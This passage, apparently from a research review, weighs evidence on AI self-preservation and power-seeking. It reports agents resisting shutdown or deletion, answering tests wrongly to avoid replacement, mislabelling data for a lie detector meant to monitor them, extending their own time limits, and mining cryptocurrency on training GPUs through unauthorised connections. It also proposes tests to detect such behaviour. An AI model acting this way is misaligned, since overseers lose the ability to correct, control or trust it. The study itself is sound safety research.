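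The rise from 4 to 37 also suggests that usefulness matters. In 74 of the 83 cases that a transcript review confirmed, the agent tried the official route before taking the shortcut. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the official route to more credits was blocked, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

These shortcuts served the task, and only some of them kept a machine running or gained computing power. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how an agent acts when its own fate is at stake. In its 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion. The paper counts a response as self-preservation if the agent resists, delays or prevents a step that the person needs but that would shut down, replace, restrict or retrain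 the agent.

Across 15 models and 6,944 episodes, the agents did this 26.4% of the time, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate was highest, at 69%, for decisions about giving up access or computing power, although researchers have given more attention to whether agents accept shutdown.

The overall rate is much higher than in *Instrumental Choices*, partly because the definition is broader and the basic scenarios combine eight pressures towards self-preservation. The count includes an agent that protests and then complies. It also includes one that hands the decision back to the person, which Claude Haiku 5.5 did in 43% of its cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can be reasonable, but in 70% of all counted cases, the step the person needed never happened.

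In *SurvAIval*, agents prevented the needed step in 24% of episodes when it meant permanent deletion, but in 12% when it meant a restricted mode. By contrast, the existential framing in *Instrumental Choices* had no noticeable effect. The results may differ because an agent in *SurvAIval* can avoid deletion by not taking the step.

Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios that differ only in who bears the cost of a decision:

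| Decision | Rate in one version | Rate in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a knowledge test wrongly on purpose | 24% if a high score leads to the agent's replacement and deletion | 5% if the score has no such consequence |
| Mislabelling data for a lie detector | 21% if it will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or a person |
| Resisting a cost cut | 51% if it removes the agent | 64% if it removes an ordinary tool |
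| Resisting an order to uninstall itself and delete its memory | 54% if the memory holds a clinic's only copy of some notes | 10% if it doesn't |

In the knowledge test and the lie detector, the behaviour becomes much rarer when the agent has nothing to lose, so both cases pass the check of removing the benefit. The cost cut fails this check because the agent defends an ordinary tool at least as readily as itself. It probably has some other reason, such as a dislike of losing something useful. In the last pair, the agent faces the same removal in both versions, so the difference comes from the clinic's notes.

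### Agents that took more time or hardware

Some of the best-known cases come from ordinary research and training. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system of the same name that runs machine learning experiments and writes papers about them. The paper reports that when some experiments exceeded their time limits, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until somebody intervened.

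Extending the time limit could have helped an experiment finish, and the developers hadn't asked for it. But they don't report how often the system extended the limit, or whether it did so less often when an experiment didn't need more time. They could have checked by setting an equally editable limit on experiments that finish with time to spare. If the system had extended those limits just as often, the need for more time couldn't have been the reason. The relaunching looks more like a programming mistake, since the developers describe no benefit from it.

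*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a more serious incident during the training of ROME, a language-model agent. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers first suspected an outside attacker or a configuration error, but traced the traffic to episodes in which the agent was running code. They found that it had used some of the processors (GPUs) assigned to training to mine cryptocurrency, and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. The agent wasn't prompted to do any of this, and its tasks didn't require it.

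The developers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of training an agent by reinforcement learning, but their account doesn't establish that the mining was instrumental. Mining took computing power away from training, and they describe no way in which the proceeds could have raised the agent's reward. It may have been an accidental look-alike, which Fourie distinguishes from behaviour that follows from a system's imposed end. To test this, the developers could check whether mining became more common in training runs where it raised the reward than in runs where it couldn't.

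Such incidents have one advantage over benchmarks because nobody set them up to provoke the behaviour. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour and mostly excludes staged demonstrations. But we can't tell from an anecdote how often an agent had the same opportunity and ignored it.

### Competing explanations

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two influential studies of self-preservation. One put 16 models into crises where a harmful action was the only way to preserve their goals. The paper calls self-preservation "weakly plausible" on this evidence, because the studies can't distinguish instrumental behaviour from simpler patterns that the scenarios triggered.

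Four explanations recur in this debate, and different changes to a test should affect each of them:

| Explanation | Change that should make the action rarer | Change that should matter less |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | Make the action useless | Tell the same situation as a different story |
| Conflicting instructions | State which instruction has priority | Change the benefit but leave the conflict |
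| Imitation of stories | Change the stories in training or the framing of the scene | Make the action useless |
| Habit of completing tasks | Stop rewarding completion in training | Cancel the task |

Instrumental reasoning and conflicting instructions can both contribute to the same action. An agent might resist shutdown both because it gives the maths problems priority and because it has worked out that it needs to stay on to solve them. In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the official route made the shortcut more useful, but it also put the order to finish in direct conflict with the ban on the shortcut. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs where the official route was blocked. A reminder of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, so instructions mattered as well as usefulness. A test that kept clear instructions fixed and changed only the benefit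 of the action would better separate the two influences.

Imitation is plausible because language models learn from text that includes many stories about disobedient machines. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested its influence by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different texts about AI. They then asked each model, acting as an AI assistant, to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one that always had some instrumental appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

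A model with ordinary training data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs, about 1% of the training text, raised this to 51%, while adding a similar amount about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. The benefits described in the questions stayed the same, so the added documents must have changed the answers. The evidence is stronger for the documents about well-behaved AIs. On questions that the added documents didn't cover, they lowered the rate to 6%, while the documents about badly behaved AIs left it at 40%.

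The way testers describe a situation can also affect how an agent behaves. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked another agent for its energy in 83.3% of trials when energy was running out. Calling the situation a game reduced this to 16.7%. These percentages are consistent with just six trials per condition, with five attacks in the first and one in the second, and the other four models never attacked under either description. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect, in which telling agents they were in an evaluation reduced self-preservation from 68% to 60%.

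Playing an assigned role may also explain some apparent self-preservation. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models the same performance figures twice and asked whether to keep or replace an AI system. Each model answered once as that system and once as its replacement. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the models sided more than 40% of the time with whichever system they were playing.

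Migliarini and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards self-preservation, but an agent that argues for whichever side it is assigned would give the same answers. More reasoning usually reduced the effect. The rate was 33.2% for a version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering and 76.6% for the version that doesn't. If the models had reached their recommendations by calculating that survival served their goals, extra reasoning would more likely have strengthened the bias.

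A habit of completing tasks requires no such calculation. Training rewards an agent for finishing, so it may continue after a request to stop simply because continuing is what usually comes next. This fits many of the failures Biyani and colleagues recorded. On SWE-bench, 52.1% of the non-compliant responses gave no reason, and most consisted of another command for the task. Failures there also became more common towards the end of a recording, rising from 0.3% to 1.2%. But on Terminal-Bench they peaked around the middle, and the low failure rate for cancelled tasks suggests that habit isn't the whole explanation.

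To separate habit from planning, testers could give an agent a way to keep running that it never encountered in training. If it used this method only when it had work left, habit would be a poor explanation. Testers could also compare the same model before and after it is trained on task outcomes.

### A test for a stage that only learns

The agents in the shutdown tests and benchmarks choose actions, and their training has typically rewarded successful results. These experiments therefore test Hibbard's account of how unintended instrumental actions arise, and the comparisons in *Instrumental Choices* give it some support. The experiments can't confirm or refute his claim that a pure learner avoids such actions, whatever rate they find among agents.

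The base models of Tice and colleagues come closer, because when they gave the answers described above, they had learned only to predict text. But they were asked what an AI assistant would do. A model that predicts resistance may be accurately describing the AIs in its training data, without gaining anything from the answer. To test Hibbard's claim, engineers would have to check whether a learner distorts its reports about the world in ways that benefit itself.

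Engineers could train a predictor on a finished record that includes documents about how people will use its reports. For half the test questions, the documents would say that engineers will give the predictor a second machine if it reports a probability above 50%, and for the other half, if it reports one below 50%. The engineers would choose questions whose correct probabilities they know and whose true answers don't depend on the report or the machine, then assign them to the two groups by tossing a coin.

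If the predictor only learns, its average error should be the same in both groups. If it is seeking the machine, its reports should be too high in one group and too low in the other. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 1,000 independent questions in each group, the engineers would usually detect a difference of about 0.6 points between the average errors.

Finding no difference would mean little if the predictor couldn't predict which reports would lead to getting the machine. The engineers should test this separately by asking it what each report would lead to and checking its answers. They also need to confirm that the test can detect the behaviour. They could do this by training a second predictor with feedback, scoring it on later results that a second machine would improve. If this predictor didn't distort its reports either, the test might be too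 weak.

Another version would use ordinary training but keep whichever predictors obtained the most machines. This would extend Krueger and colleagues' hidden-incentive experiments from toy learners to a predictor that can predict the effects of its own reports.

The search for a model needs its own test, since Hibbard's argument about incentives covers only the choice of report. Engineers could give the search procedure a command that requests a second machine, which would speed up the search in half the runs and have no effect in the rest. A fixed loop through the candidate models would never use the command. If a procedure that learns where to search used the command mainly in runs where the machine helped, the learning stage would be seeking computing power, even if all its reports were accurate.

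Both tests could miss a deceptive subagent that recognised them, so a pass would be weaker evidence if the predictor can tell tests from ordinary use.
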